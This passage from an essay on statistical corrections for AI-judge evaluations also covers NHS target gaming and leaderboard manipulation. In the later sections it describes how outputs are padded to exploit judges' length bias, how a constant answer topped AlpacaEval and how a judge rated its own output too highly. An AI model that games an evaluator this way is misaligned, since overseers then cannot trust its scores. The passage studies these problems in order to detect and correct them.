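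Fiedler recommends estimating *J* for each system before sharing error rates between them, but a shared correction can be wrong even when the estimates are similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the judge's *J* did not clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

The correction also needs enough labels for both positive and negative cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which measures how often models recommend items missing from a catalogue, the specificity for one dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used more labels to test a classifier that decides whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper are similar. It estimated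 sensitivity from 70 labels (61 correct) and specificity from 94 (91 correct). But the labelled sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the paper had to assume that the same error rates applied to those pairs.

### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians found a way to avoid error rates altogether. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) measures the average gap between the cheap prediction and the trusted label in the labelled sample, then subtracts it from the average prediction for everything else:

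$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here *Ŷ_j* is the judge's verdict on labelled answer *j*, *Y_j* is the trusted label, and *m* is the number of labels. For system B, the judge passes 73% of a typical labelled sample and the experts pass 60%, so the evaluator subtracts 13 points from the judge's overall pass rate. For system A, the figures are 59% and 70%, so the evaluator adds 11 points. The same formula works for marks out of ten.

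If the trusted labels are sound, subtracting the average gap between the judge's scores and those labels removes the combined effect of length, formatting, authorship and anything else that sways the judge. This works even when the evaluator doesn't know why the judge errs and so couldn't include the cause in a regression. However, each system needs its own labels.

According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions make the estimate less precise but not invalid. It also warns against using the same data to train the predictor and correct it, because the errors then look too small and the intervals are too narrow. An evaluator who rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge's scores agree with 200 expert labels therefore needs fresh labels for the correction.

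A later version, *PPI++* (2023), adds a weight *λ* that controls how much the estimate relies on the judge:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{unlabelled}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

The estimate now starts from *Ȳ*, the share of good answers among the labelled ones. If the judge passes 76% of the labelled answers but 73% of the unlabelled ones, the labelled sample was probably a little better than average, so the estimate is lowered by *λ* times 3 points. Setting *λ* = 0 ignores the judge, and setting *λ* = 1 gives the original formula. The software picks the *λ* that minimizes the estimate's variance.

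### How many labels a judge can save

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these estimators mathematically. For pass-or-fail verdicts and large samples, they proved that the tuned version is as precise as any well-behaved estimator can be, that the original version is less precise unless the judge is perfect, and that Rogan–Gladen is the least precise of the three. Their formulas give these margins for system B with 200 labelled answers and 5,000 unlabelled ones:

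| Method | 95% margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen with B's own error rates | ±9.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.9 |
| Tuned version | ±5.5 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse here than ignoring the judge. It uses the labelled sample only to estimate the judge's error rates, and doesn't use the sample's direct evidence that 60% of the answers are good. In simulations with a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Chen and colleagues found that Rogan–Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of the tuned method.

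They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, with 414 to 494 votes for each pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and a random tenth of the votes served as trusted labels. Over 1,000 random splits, intervals around the judge's uncorrected win rate never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and rival. The tuned method's 90% intervals contained the true win rate about 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen.

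That is a clear improvement on Rogan–Gladen, but not on using the labels without a judge. The usual formula for a percentage would give an interval about 0.25 wide from the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone. On these data the judges seem to have added no precision, probably because they agreed so poorly with the voters (their *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46).

When unlabelled answers are plentiful, using a judge multiplies the effective number of trusted labels by about 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and those labels. For system B, 200 labels give about as much precision as 310 would without the judge. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. The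 reduction in their experiments was even smaller. This limit matters most for the strongest new models, since no better model is available to judge them.

Using a judge saves even less labelling when comparing two versions of a system. Li (2026), *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied coding agents, which are language models that write and run code to fix reported problems. Successive versions tend to solve and fail the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where their results differ, and the judge's verdicts predict those differences less well than they predict success. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge made the interval only 5% narrower, about the same improvement as labelling nine more tasks.

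Judges can still be useful despite these results. If a judge's scores correlate with the trusted labels at 0.9, adding them would help about as much as having five times as many labels. But an evaluator should measure the correlation before paying for thousands of judge scores.

### Reusing labels from an earlier version

Because labels are expensive, a developer who releases a new version every month will be tempted to reuse the judge's error rates from the previous version. In the invented example, a developer who replaced A with B and kept the error rates measured on A would estimate B's quality at (0.73 − 0.10)/0.70, or 90%. The developer would conclude that quality had risen by 20 points, although it had actually fallen by 10.

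Li compared 20 pairs of agent configurations, mostly successive versions, on 250 software problems, using three AI judges and automated tests as the trusted labels. The judges' uncorrected comparisons were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting them with the judges' error rates on the older version increased the average error to 19.5 points.

The main reason is that the judges accepted wrong solutions from strong agents more readily than from weak ones, even on the same problem. Across 35 agents, the rank correlation between an agent's true success rate and how often the judges accepted its failures averaged 0.82. A strong agent's mistakes presumably look more like correct work. The solutions were software patches rather than prose, and Li does not examine padding, but a judge lenient towards fluent, detailed text could produce the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*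 (2025) likewise recommends calibrating every combination of judge and model against known answers.

### The surrogate index

Economists came to the problem from slow outcomes. A job training programme may affect earnings for decades, and a government doesn't want to wait that long to find out whether it works. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combined several early measures, such as employment and earnings in the first quarters, into a prediction of the later outcome. In symbols, the index is

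$$f(S,X) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

where *S* stands for the early measures, *X* for characteristics people had beforehand, and *Y* for the late outcome. Researchers estimate *f* from older data in which they can see all three. They then compute the average index for people who received the programme and for people who did not, and the difference estimates the programme's long-term effect. For a Californian programme, Athey and colleagues showed that six quarters of employment data could have stood in for nine years of waiting, with standard errors 35% smaller.

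Medical researchers have long used single surrogates, such as tumour size in place of survival. Companies now use the term more loosely. Those in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) sometimes use "surrogate index" for any short-run result that they treat as a long-run one, perhaps after multiplying it by a conversion factor.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method. The first is that nothing unmeasured affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome, which random assignment ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that once *S* and *X* are known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. The third, comparability, is that *f* is the same in the old data and the new.

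For an AI judge, the treatment is the choice of system, *S* is the judge's score, and *Y* is the trusted label. Surrogacy then means that two answers with the same score are equally likely to be good, whichever system wrote them. This is false in the invented example, where a passing answer is good 95% of the time if it comes from A and 78% if it comes from B.

Adding length as an input to *f* may fix this. If long answers that pass are good less often than short ones that pass, *f* can learn the difference from the labels and give long answers less credit. Unlike length control, a surrogate index uses the labels to estimate how good a longer answer with a given score is. This answers the bad-control objection to the extent that the labels are sound and the relationship between score, length and quality holds for each system.

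When surrogacy fails badly, a change can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome even though the two are positively related. This is called the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a product change that raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention. The same can happen with an AI judge. Suppose that under an old prompt the average answer gets a 6 from the judge and deserves a 6. A new prompt adds padding, so the average answer gets an 8 but deserves a 5. Under either prompt, better answers still get higher scores than worse ones, so an evaluator who checked the correlation within one prompt would find nothing wrong.

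A surrogate index can work well when its assumptions roughly hold. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to decide which customers a company should target, then checked it against actual revenue after 18 months. From the second month on, effect estimates based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Targeting customers directly on their early revenue was not detectably better than what the company already did.

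### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, adapted the surrogate index to AI judges and added a test of whether it still holds for each new system. They took 4,961 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena and had five systems answer all of them:

- Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary prompt, which served as the base
- the same model and prompt with a different random seed
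- the same model with a modified prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a system set up to give poor and confusing answers

GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, was the cheap judge. The trusted labels were scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per answer.

The calibration uses labelled answers from the base system. The software first fits a smooth curve that predicts GPT-5's score from the judge's score and the answer's length. It then ranks the answers by this prediction and applies isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never goes down as the prediction rises. Suppose three equal groups of answers, in rising order of prediction, have average labels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The last two are out of order, so isotonic regression merges them and gives both 0.65, which leaves the overall average unchanged. The software then applies the function to every answer from every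 system.

The results below are averages over sample sizes from 500 to about 5,000 prompts and over different shares of labelled answers. The last two rows leave out the deliberately bad system.

| | Raw judge score | Calibrated | Calibrated with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems in the right order | 90.9% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Typical error in a system's score, on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
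| 95% intervals that contain the true score | 0% | about 95% | about 95% |

Calibration greatly improves the confidence intervals. An interval computed from the judge's raw scores accounts only for the random choice of prompts, so with thousands of prompts it becomes very narrow around a wrong score. In 50 repeated runs, it never contained the true score. Landesberg and Narayan refit the calibration on many resampled versions of the data so that their intervals also include the uncertainty from calibrating with only 5% of the labels. With 1,000 prompts, that uncertainty made up about 90% of the total variance.

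The gain in ranking is modest, and most of it comes from including length. In the best-known result, with about 5,000 prompts and trusted labels for 5% of them, the calibrated scores put 99% of pairs in the right order. But the test compared only five systems, which make ten pairs, and four of those pairs include a system designed to be bad. A leaderboard with a dozen good models would be a harder test. Including length also made the estimates of each system's level slightly less accurate.

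The test for new systems, which Landesberg and Narayan call a transport audit, checks whether the average residual is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new system}}\,[\,Y - f(S,X)\,] = 0$$

To audit a new system, an evaluator collects about 50 to 200 trusted labels on its answers and compares their average with the average calibrated score. The second-seed, modified-prompt and larger-model systems passed. The bad system failed because its trusted labels averaged 0.31 below its calibrated scores (a residual of −0.31), almost a third of the scale. It still ranked last, but the researchers' rule is to report no absolute score for a system that fails until the evaluator recalibrates with labels on that system's answers. The audit also detected milder overrating, from self-preference, when GPT-4o-mini judged its own code (an average residual of −0.065).

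Such an audit would also have exposed the system that topped AlpacaEval by giving the same answer to every prompt, because any expert would have failed that answer each time it appeared in the sample.

An average error of zero can hide errors that cancel. If the calibrated scores overrate a system's long answers and underrate its short ones, the system can still pass, but its score becomes wrong when users ask more questions that call for long answers. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in each tenth of the score range. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) goes further with multicalibration, which requires a judge's stated probabilities to be right within many overlapping groups. Among answers that the judge gives an 80% chance of winning, about 80% of the wordy ones should win, as should about 80% of those from the judge's own model family, and the same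 should hold for other groups. In tests on pairwise preferences, this reduced the errors within groups and also improved the judge's predictions.

The 99% result cost $4.05, compared with $55 for labelling everything with GPT-5, but the $4.05 excludes the audits. Calibration took about 250 labels, and auditing the four other systems at 50 to 200 labels each would take another 200 to 800. If human experts supplied the labels, the audits could cost more than the calibration.

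The more serious limitation is that the experiment's trusted labels are GPT-5's scores, not human judgements. The experiment shows that calibration can make a cheap model's scores match a better model's, which is useful to someone who already trusts the better model. If GPT-5 also overrates long answers, the calibration will reproduce that bias and the audit will not detect it.

A separate experiment compared Landesberg and Narayan's method with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 preference pairs from the arena, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Both methods gave valid intervals, but Landesberg and Narayan's were about nine times narrower, partly because their method uses the judge's full score instead of a pass or fail.

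Rogan–Gladen did better when the share of wins in the labelled sample differed from the share in the test data. Its estimates stayed accurate, whereas the calibrated scores were off by as much as 0.14, because a calibrated score depends on how common good answers are. If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, 95% of the answers it passes are good when 70% of all answers are good, but only 77% are good when the overall share is 30%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity, which Rogan–Gladen relies on, need not change. An evaluator who has collected extra labels on bad answers therefore has to reweight the labels before calibrating, or use Rogan–Gladen.

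### When judged scores can replace a live trial

Companies often want to know things that labels on individual answers can't show, such as whether a new prompt will make customers more likely to get their problem solved. They usually find out with an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify published in October, Schultzberg (2026) asks when a company can skip the test and decide from an AI judge's scores.

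The company needs trial-level surrogacy, an idea from research on clinical trials. Across many past changes to the product, those that raised the judged score more must also have helped users more. A judge's agreement with people about individual answers doesn't guarantee this. Schultzberg proves that trial-level surrogacy is logically independent of surrogacy at the level of individual users. Judged quality might fully explain each user's behaviour within every test and still fail to predict which changes help, because the link between quality and behaviour could differ between changes.

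If the true effects of past changes follow a normal distribution, the expected benefit to users of a change with a judged gain of *x* is

$$m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{\Omega_{SY}}{\Omega_{SS}+\sigma_S^2}\,(x-\mu_S)$$

Here *μ_S* and *μ_Y* are the average judged gain and the average benefit across past changes. *Ω_SS* is the variance of the true judged gains, *Ω_SY* is their covariance with the benefits, and *σ_S*² is the sampling error in the new judged gain. The company ships the change if the chance of no benefit is small enough, drops it if the chance of a benefit is small enough, and otherwise runs the test.

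Schultzberg gives the example of a customer support agent for which judged gains explain 60% of the variation in real benefits. If the company accepts a 5% risk of a wrong decision, the formula, with his other figures, implies shipping a change when the judged gain is at least 3.8 points and dropping it when the judged loss is at least 3.9. About nine changes in ten fall between those limits and still need a live test, even though most evaluators would call the relationship strong.

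The relationship is also hard to measure because both the judged gains and the test results are noisy. In the same illustration, calculating directly from the records would suggest that judged gains explain only 24% of the variation, but subtracting the known noise recovers the 60%.

This correction does not help if the judge's accuracy differs between the two versions. A judge that is equally accurate on both only shrinks the measured difference between them. If the judge is more lenient towards the new version because its outputs are longer, the scores can show an improvement when quality has fallen, as in the change from A to B.

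Once the rule is in use, the company stops testing the changes it ships or drops, so it no longer sees whether large judged gains still benefit users. Developers who learn which changes pass may start making changes that raise only the judged score, and the results of the remaining tests could look the same as before. Schultzberg recommends running live tests on a random share of the changes that would otherwise ship without a test.

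The paper's one application to real records gave discouraging results. Across 183 interventions from an archive of A/B tests by the media site Upworthy, the judged effects only weakly predicted the real ones, although both were measured precisely. Under the rule, all 183 still needed a live test. These interventions were not changes to a language model, so a company with a good judge and similar past changes may do better, but it would have to show this from its own records.

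### How reliable the trusted labels are

All of these corrections move the judge's average towards the labels, so errors in the labels carry over into the corrected scores. People often disagree about the right label, but *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that they agree or that a fixed procedure has settled their disagreements. In one of the datasets that Li used, two experts judged whether web-browsing agents had succeeded in the same 84 attempts, and their judgments matched for 89.3% of them. If their mistakes were independent and equally frequent, each expert was wrong about 6% of the time.

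Random labeling mistakes of this size would shrink a true gap of 10 points between two systems only to about 9. They do more harm to the Rogan–Gladen correction, because a wrong label makes a correct verdict by the judge count as an error.

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology ran simulations to estimate how many raters an evaluation needs, using data on toxic comments, chatbot safety and offensive language. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports that they found the usual three to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable comparisons generally need more than ten. About 1,000 total ratings could be enough if the evaluator divided them well between items and raters.

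Other simulations give much larger numbers. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), detecting the difference between two models with one measure of error required at least 25 raters on each of 1,000 items. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's consistent habits, such as being strict on every item, the best number of raters for one dataset rose from 40 to 100. The required number depends on how similar the models are and on what the evaluator wants to measure, so none of these figures is a general rule.

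For an average win rate, which most of the corrections estimate, labeling more answers is usually better than collecting more ratings of each. Suppose an evaluator can pay for 1,000 ratings, and 60% of the variance in a single rating comes from differences between answers and 40% from disagreement between raters. One rating on each of 1,000 answers gives a margin of error of about 3 points. Ten ratings on each of 100 answers give about 8 points, because the extra ratings don't reduce the error from sampling only 100 answers. According to both The Decoder's report and the 2024 simulations, many items with few raters work best when only the majority verdict or the number of wins matters. Many raters per item are worth paying for when the evaluator wants to know how divided people are.

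Adding raters does not correct a preference that they share. AlpacaEval's crowd workers preferred longer answers. If quality only partly justified that preference, labels from ten such workers per answer would be more precise but have the same length bias. Labels can also pick up the judge's errors. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which could have biased the labels towards it. A second pass over 59 items with the verdict hidden reproduced 94.9% of the labels, but the items on the form had also changed, so the paper does not treat this as a test of the problem.

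An evaluator can avoid the second fault by hiding the judge's scores and the systems' names from the raters. To check for the first, the evaluator could run a padding test on the raters, showing each of them only one version of an answer. If the padded versions get better labels, the evaluator needs to change the instructions or the raters before using their labels to correct the judge's length bias.

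## Public management: evidence from gamed targets, and its remedies applied to AI evaluation

Regression and trusted labels correct a score for a judge's errors, but they do less about developers who learn how the scoring works and adapt to it. Governments have faced that problem for much longer, because they set targets for schools, police forces and hospitals whose managers want good results. One well-documented case is England's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) in the early 2000s. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) examined how its hospitals and ambulance services responded to targets and suggested ways to make targets harder to game.

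### Taking a part for the whole

From 2001 the Department of Health published a yearly star rating for NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. The rating reduced about 50 kinds of targets to one score. Managers of low-scoring trusts risked public embarrassment and dismissal, and Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror".

Such a system depends on the assumption that the measured part of the work can stand for the whole, which Bevan and Hood call synecdoche. They also use an older distinction between indicators that work like dials and those that work like tin openers. Waiting time is close to a dial, because a shorter wait is better and a clock can measure it. A hospital's crude death rate is a tin opener, because a high rate may mean poor care or sicker patients and is therefore only a reason to investigate. The department had no usable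 data on much of the quality of care.

One study that Bevan and Hood cited found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. A trust could hold the top rating of three stars while one of its clinical services was scandalously poor.

### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

Bevan and Hood take three kinds of gaming from studies of Soviet factories and look for them in English health care.

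A ratchet effect occurs when officials base next year's target on this year's result. A manager who far exceeds the target gets a harder one, so managers have a reason to hold back. Soviet directors reportedly aimed for 105% of the plan and never for 125%. Researchers found the same effect in NHS cost targets in the 1990s.

A threshold effect occurs when results cluster around a target, because trusts below it try harder and trusts above it can let their results slip without penalty. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and they tended to meet that target but not exceed it by much. Some allegedly did so by moving depots from the countryside to towns, which would have left rural patients waiting longer.

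Output distortion means reaching the target in a way that worsens something nobody measures, or changing what the figures record. One hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Length bias is closest to output distortion. In the multitask model, a reward for elaboration can draw effort away from accuracy, as the eye clinic's target drew appointments away from existing patients. Ratchets matter less on a leaderboard, because a developer competes against rivals and gains nothing by holding back. Threshold effects are likely where a company releases any change whose judged gain passes a fixed mark. If that mark is 3.8 points, as in Schultzberg's illustration, a developer whose change has gained 3.5 has a strong reason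 to make up the difference by any means, including longer answers.

### What the figures concealed, and what improved

Emergency departments had to see patients within four hours. In 2002/03, official figures showed that 139 of 158 hospital trusts did this for 90% of their patients, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%.

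To meet a four-hour target, some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the measurement period. A separate target required a hospital bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds.

Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of responses falls fairly smoothly as times get longer, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes and few responses just after it. Trusts also defined life-threatening emergencies differently, with the category covering under 10% of calls in some trusts and over 50% in others.

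Bevan and Hood cite studies in which between 7% and 33% of the organisations gamed their figures. They consider the evidence patchy because no one had audited the data systematically, and they could not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

Some of the improvement was surely real. In the patient surveys, which hospitals could not edit, the share of patients seen within four hours rose by eight percentage points in two years. Before star ratings, some ambulance trusts reached only 40% of the most urgent calls in time, and by 2003 the worst reached nearly 70%. Changing recorded times from just over eight minutes to just under could explain a rise that large only if more than a quarter of these calls fell in that narrow band, though a trust could also change which calls it counted.

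The other countries of the UK did not adopt the star ratings, which makes a rough natural experiment possible. In March 2003 almost nobody in England was recorded as waiting over a year for planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* (2014), a summary of Bevan's later research, notes that funding and goals were broadly similar across the four countries. It adds that Scotland caught up with England after making its managers more accountable for targets.

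Later studies looked for hidden harms from the targets and found few. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland and concluded that the targets shortened waits without drawing activity away from less closely monitored care or worsening patients' health at discharge. *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) tested for side effects of the four-hour emergency target and found no evidence of them.

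These results are consistent with the reports of gaming, because averages over many hospitals can improve while some hospitals cheat, and 25 eye patients would hardly change an average. But the results do show that evidence of gaming is a poor reason to abandon a measure. LSE concludes that targets with sanctions can work when they accurately capture something important and are hard to manipulate, and that gaming may undermine them when they are only proxies. By that standard, a score for open-ended answers is more vulnerable than a waiting-time target, since it measures quality much less directly than a clock measures waiting.

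### How the health evidence reached AI

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, brought this work into AI. They retell Bevan and Hood's three kinds of gaming and argue that the danger is greater in machine learning, where training consists of optimising a measure. (They also simplify the best-known figure, reporting that 90% of patients were officially seen within four hours, when the original figure is the number of trusts that reached 90%.)

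Their examples include a precursor of the AI judge, essay-grading software used by at least 22 US states. It graded mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. Computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scored well. Essays by students in mainland China, which were long and used advanced vocabulary, got higher marks from the software than from expert graders, possibly because the students had memorised passages.

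Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several measures, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system affects. The first two correspond to remedies from public management. Their paper reviews cases, so it shows that the problem occurs in AI but not that the remedies solve it there.

### Monitoring that developers cannot predict

Emergency departments knew when they would be measured, so they could bring in extra staff for that period. Bevan and Hood suggest that officials publish the procedure in advance and the details afterwards, but leave some uncertainty about what they will measure or when. Similarly, drivers may know where speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on or what speed triggers them.

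Bevan and Hood argue for this but do not test it. One of their examples is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients. A statistical method applied to old records would have identified him in 1988. They argue that if he had known the method and its threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. They treat this as an instance of Goodhart's law.

AI evaluation has similar practices, though they seem to have developed independently. Some benchmarks keep their questions secret, and arena visitors type new prompts every day. Both make it harder to memorise answers, but neither discourages padding, which works on nearly any question. The constant text that topped AlpacaEval was tuned without the test questions.

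A developer with enough data from Chatbot Arena can also prepare for questions it has not seen, because the type of question can be predictable even when individual questions are not. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues trained models on a fixed number of examples and varied the share that came from the arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on Arena-Hard, whose prompts resemble the arena's, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited.

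An evaluator could instead vary the judge, so that a developer knows it will be one of the five in Soumik's padding test but not which one. Those judges' preferences for the longer answer ranged from +0.44 to −0.12 and averaged +0.18. Padding would still help on average, but less than if Llama were the only judge. To remove that advantage, the evaluator would have to choose judges whose length biases cancel out, and a developer could still look for weaknesses that all the judges share.

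Uncertainty may also work less well on a model than on a manager. A manager who dislikes risk may spread effort over everything an inspector might check. A training algorithm usually raises the average reward over many examples, so if the judge is varied at random, the model adapts roughly to the average of the judges.

### Independent audit of the data

NHS trusts supplied much of the data that determined their own ratings. Many bodies inspected the health service, but Bevan and Hood found that nobody routinely checked the figures behind the ratings, a gap they call an "audit hole". They suspect that central government had little desire to check because it also wanted to report success.

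In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting at three. An earlier inquiry found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of those cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders. These findings are good evidence that audits detect gaming, but measuring how much audits deter it would require comparing similar trusts with and without regular audits.

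*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the nearest equivalent for an arena. It combined data on about 2 million battles with battles its researchers collected from the site between January and March 2025. It found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

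Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are equally good. Each rating contains some luck, and the highest of *N* ratings tends to be one with good luck:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

Here *β̂_k* is the estimated rating of version *k*. To check this on the live site, the researchers submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a developer allowed to withdraw the lower score would have gained. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average, enough to raise its expected share of votes against an equally good model from 50% to 53%.

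The actual advantage of private testing could be smaller, because votes cast after the release dilute the luck, or larger, because when versions differ the developer also selects for whatever voters like. Two candidate versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If voters overrate long or heavily formatted answers, a developer who picks the highest-scoring version will tend to get one that writes such answers, even if nobody trained it to. The paper also simulates the gain from testing more versions, but its figures are inconsistent: about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

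The arena's operators disputed the findings in April 2025. They argued that any developer could submit more models for testing, so a company that submitted fewer was not treated unfairly. They also saw no point in publishing scores for unreleased models, which the public cannot try. This second argument does not address the statistical problem. Without listing every unreleased model, an arena could disclose how many versions a developer tested, or base the public rating only on votes cast after the developer chose a version.

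The paper's proposals are stricter. They include publishing every score permanently, setting a public limit on private versions (three at a time, for example), and listing every model the site has removed. The researchers counted 205 public models that the site had effectively stopped showing, compared with 47 on its official list of retired models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the analysis, but the duplicate test is simple enough for anyone with access to repeat.

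The paper cites Thomas and Uminsky and opens with Goodhart's law, so it has some connection to the literature on targets. But it bases its recommendations on the arena's data and the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, and does not present them as borrowed from public audit.

### Auditing the judge

An arena audit checks who took part and which scores became public. An evaluation with an AI judge also needs an audit of the judge. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google published guidance on this in October 2026. The guidance recommends running the judge repeatedly on the same output to see whether its score is stable, comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, and using more than one judge.

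Scoring the same output several times can reveal a vague scoring guide but not length bias, because a judge that overrates padding every time still gives consistent scores.

For the comparison with experts, Google recommends a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The usual one is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of cases in which the judge and the experts agree, and *p_e* is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes an answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

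Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a judge is lenient. NUS AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes a study in which 14 models assessed feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students. The judges recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught under 25% of the incorrect feedback. Suppose 90% of the answers in a test are good, and a judge passes 96% of the good ones and fails 25% of the bad ones. It would agree with the experts 89% of the time, but chance would give 85%, so kappa is only about 0.25. Norman and colleagues found a similar drop from raw agreement to kappa for all 21 of their judges, ranging from 33 to 41 points on MT-Bench.

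Chance correction does not remove a bias that the judge and the experts share. An evaluator can learn more by calculating kappa separately for cases where the longer answer is better and cases where it is worse. The residual audit does something similar for average scores. Landesberg and Narayan have tested it on language models, although they used another model's scores as the standard.

The human labels need an audit too. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* (2026) cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long texts. More than half did not report whether the human reviewers agreed with each other, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements. As with the audit hole in the NHS, many people use the figures and few can check where they came from.

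Google's advice resembles a data audit, but Lagonsin's account links it to research on AI judges, not to public management. Researchers have tested several of the advice's components, such as chance correction and panels of judges, but the sources include no test of how the whole procedure affects developers' behaviour.

### Inspection in person

An inspector who visits a hospital can notice problems that no one thought to measure. Bevan and Hood note that some of the evidence of gaming in England came from physical inspections. They also cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors almost always left with a useful tip from staff. They suggest, plausibly, that distressed staff at Bristol Royal Infirmary, where many children died after heart surgery in the 1990s, might have told a visitor what the statistics did not show.

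In AI evaluation, the equivalent is to read what the model wrote and, for an agent, what it did. ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？* (2026), a report in Japanese, describes Google's experience with a coding agent. At first, an AI judge was given only the agent's final answers. In a test with 11 prompts, it marked three runs as failures even though they had met the criteria. In a task of this kind, an agent may check a command before running it without mentioning the check in its answer. To solve the problem, Google had the judge assess the record of the agent's tool calls and commands.

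Here a judge marked good work down because the agent's description left something out. The opposite error is also possible, since an agent whose final message lists every precaution at length may look careful whether or not it took them. Checking a record of the work, where one exists, helps against length bias because the evaluator doesn't have to rely on the agent's description. A travel blog post has no such record, so the evaluator has to read the post itself.

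Reading the answers can reveal padding that doesn't show in an average. Someone who reads 20 long answers will notice if the last third of each repeats the first. But a quick reader, like an arena voter, may be impressed by length, so it helps to give the reader a task, such as finding the sentence that answers the question or carrying out the instructions. Thomas and Uminsky's qualitative accounts are similar, but they take the idea from user research and from proposals for documenting AI models and datasets, not from public inspection. Google's use of action records appears to come from software testing. The three corrected verdicts are a very small test.

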